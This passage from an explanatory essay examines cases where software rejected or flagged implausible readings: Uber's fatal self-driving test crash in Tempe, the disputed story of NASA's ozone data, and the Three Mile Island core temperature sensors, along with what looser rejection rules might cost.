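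Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which kept an object's past positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, it identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. This suggests the problem was fixable, but Uber had changed several things at once and tested them on a crash it already knew about.

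The car also came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

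The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the software. She was streaming a video on a phone and would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been watching. The NTSB listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had trained them for this, so it knew that people crossed there, but its software did not allow for it.

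### The ozone hole

NASA's software probably did not throw out low ozone readings over Antarctica, although this is the best-known story of software rejecting a true reading. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in springtime ozone above their Antarctic station. NASA had been measuring ozone by satellite since the 1970s. In the popular version, its software had discarded the low values as errors, and NASA found them only after the British paper appeared.

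In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, the statistician Pukelsheim (1990) describes hearing this story from colleagues who could offer no evidence for it. He wrote to NASA and published the reply from Richard McPeters, who led its ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never threw data out, but flagged values below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. He blamed the myth on a colleague who had given a wrong answer in a television interview.

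According to McPeters, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags in July 1984, while it was processing data from October 1983. The scientists compared the satellite readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data they had. The station's figure was about 300 units, while the satellite's was less than 180. But the station's figure was wrong, because someone had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The false reading looked normal, so a limit on unusually low values could not have caught it.

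*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that new data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. In December, five months before the British paper came out, the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017) reproduces the summary, which is strong evidence against the claim that NASA learned of its own low readings from the British.

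However, the software was designed for a limited range of ozone values. It calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. The team had to extend the profiles to lower totals before it could map the hole.

Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment below Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours. Both sides had reputations at stake. But Farman also said that NASA knew about the low values before his paper appeared and had not deleted them, so the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly NASA examined them.

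Most of the delay had other causes. NASA's data processing ran about nine months behind, so nobody there could have seen the October 1983 values before June 1984. Checking them took about six more months, slowed by the false South Pole reading. The British group also wrote to NASA in October 1983 asking whether satellite data could confirm its low readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments. Gavin Schmidt concludes that poor communication was more to blame than overconfidence in algorithms, and the dates support this.

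The flags seem to have worked roughly as intended. They marked the strange values without deleting them, and the sudden rise in their number alerted the team. Hitomi's software also recorded how long it had gone without using the star tracker, but nobody acted on that in time.

### What looser rules might have cost

These investigations show that a rule for rejecting implausible readings can discard true ones and contribute to a disaster, but not how often this happens or how often such rules help. JAXA's report, for example, does not give the number of stray star tracker readings that the 1° limit had correctly rejected.

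Some extreme readings are wrong. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water. About half of its fuel melted, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association. Snyder (1979), in *TMI Accident*, a memo to a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mentions reports that some temperature sensors in the core had read as high as 4,000°F. Collins, in *TMI Accident*, responds that this type of sensor physically could not give a true reading above about 2,700°F.

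The figure of 4,000°F was therefore unreliable, but the core was dangerously hot. A program that deleted every impossible value would have removed a sign of real danger along with the bad number. Replacing the number with "above range" would have kept that sign.

There is a little evidence about the risk of letting Uber's test cars brake more readily. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In the 18 months before the death in Tempe, the cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed unnecessary braking. Whether Uber's braking delay was worthwhile depends on how many rear-end crashes it prevented and how harmful they would have been compared with failing to brake for a pedestrian.

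After the crash, Uber shortened the delay gradually, testing the effect at each step, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45 mph. At the higher speed, the software would have to react to objects further away, where its sensors provide less information, so false alarms might be more common.
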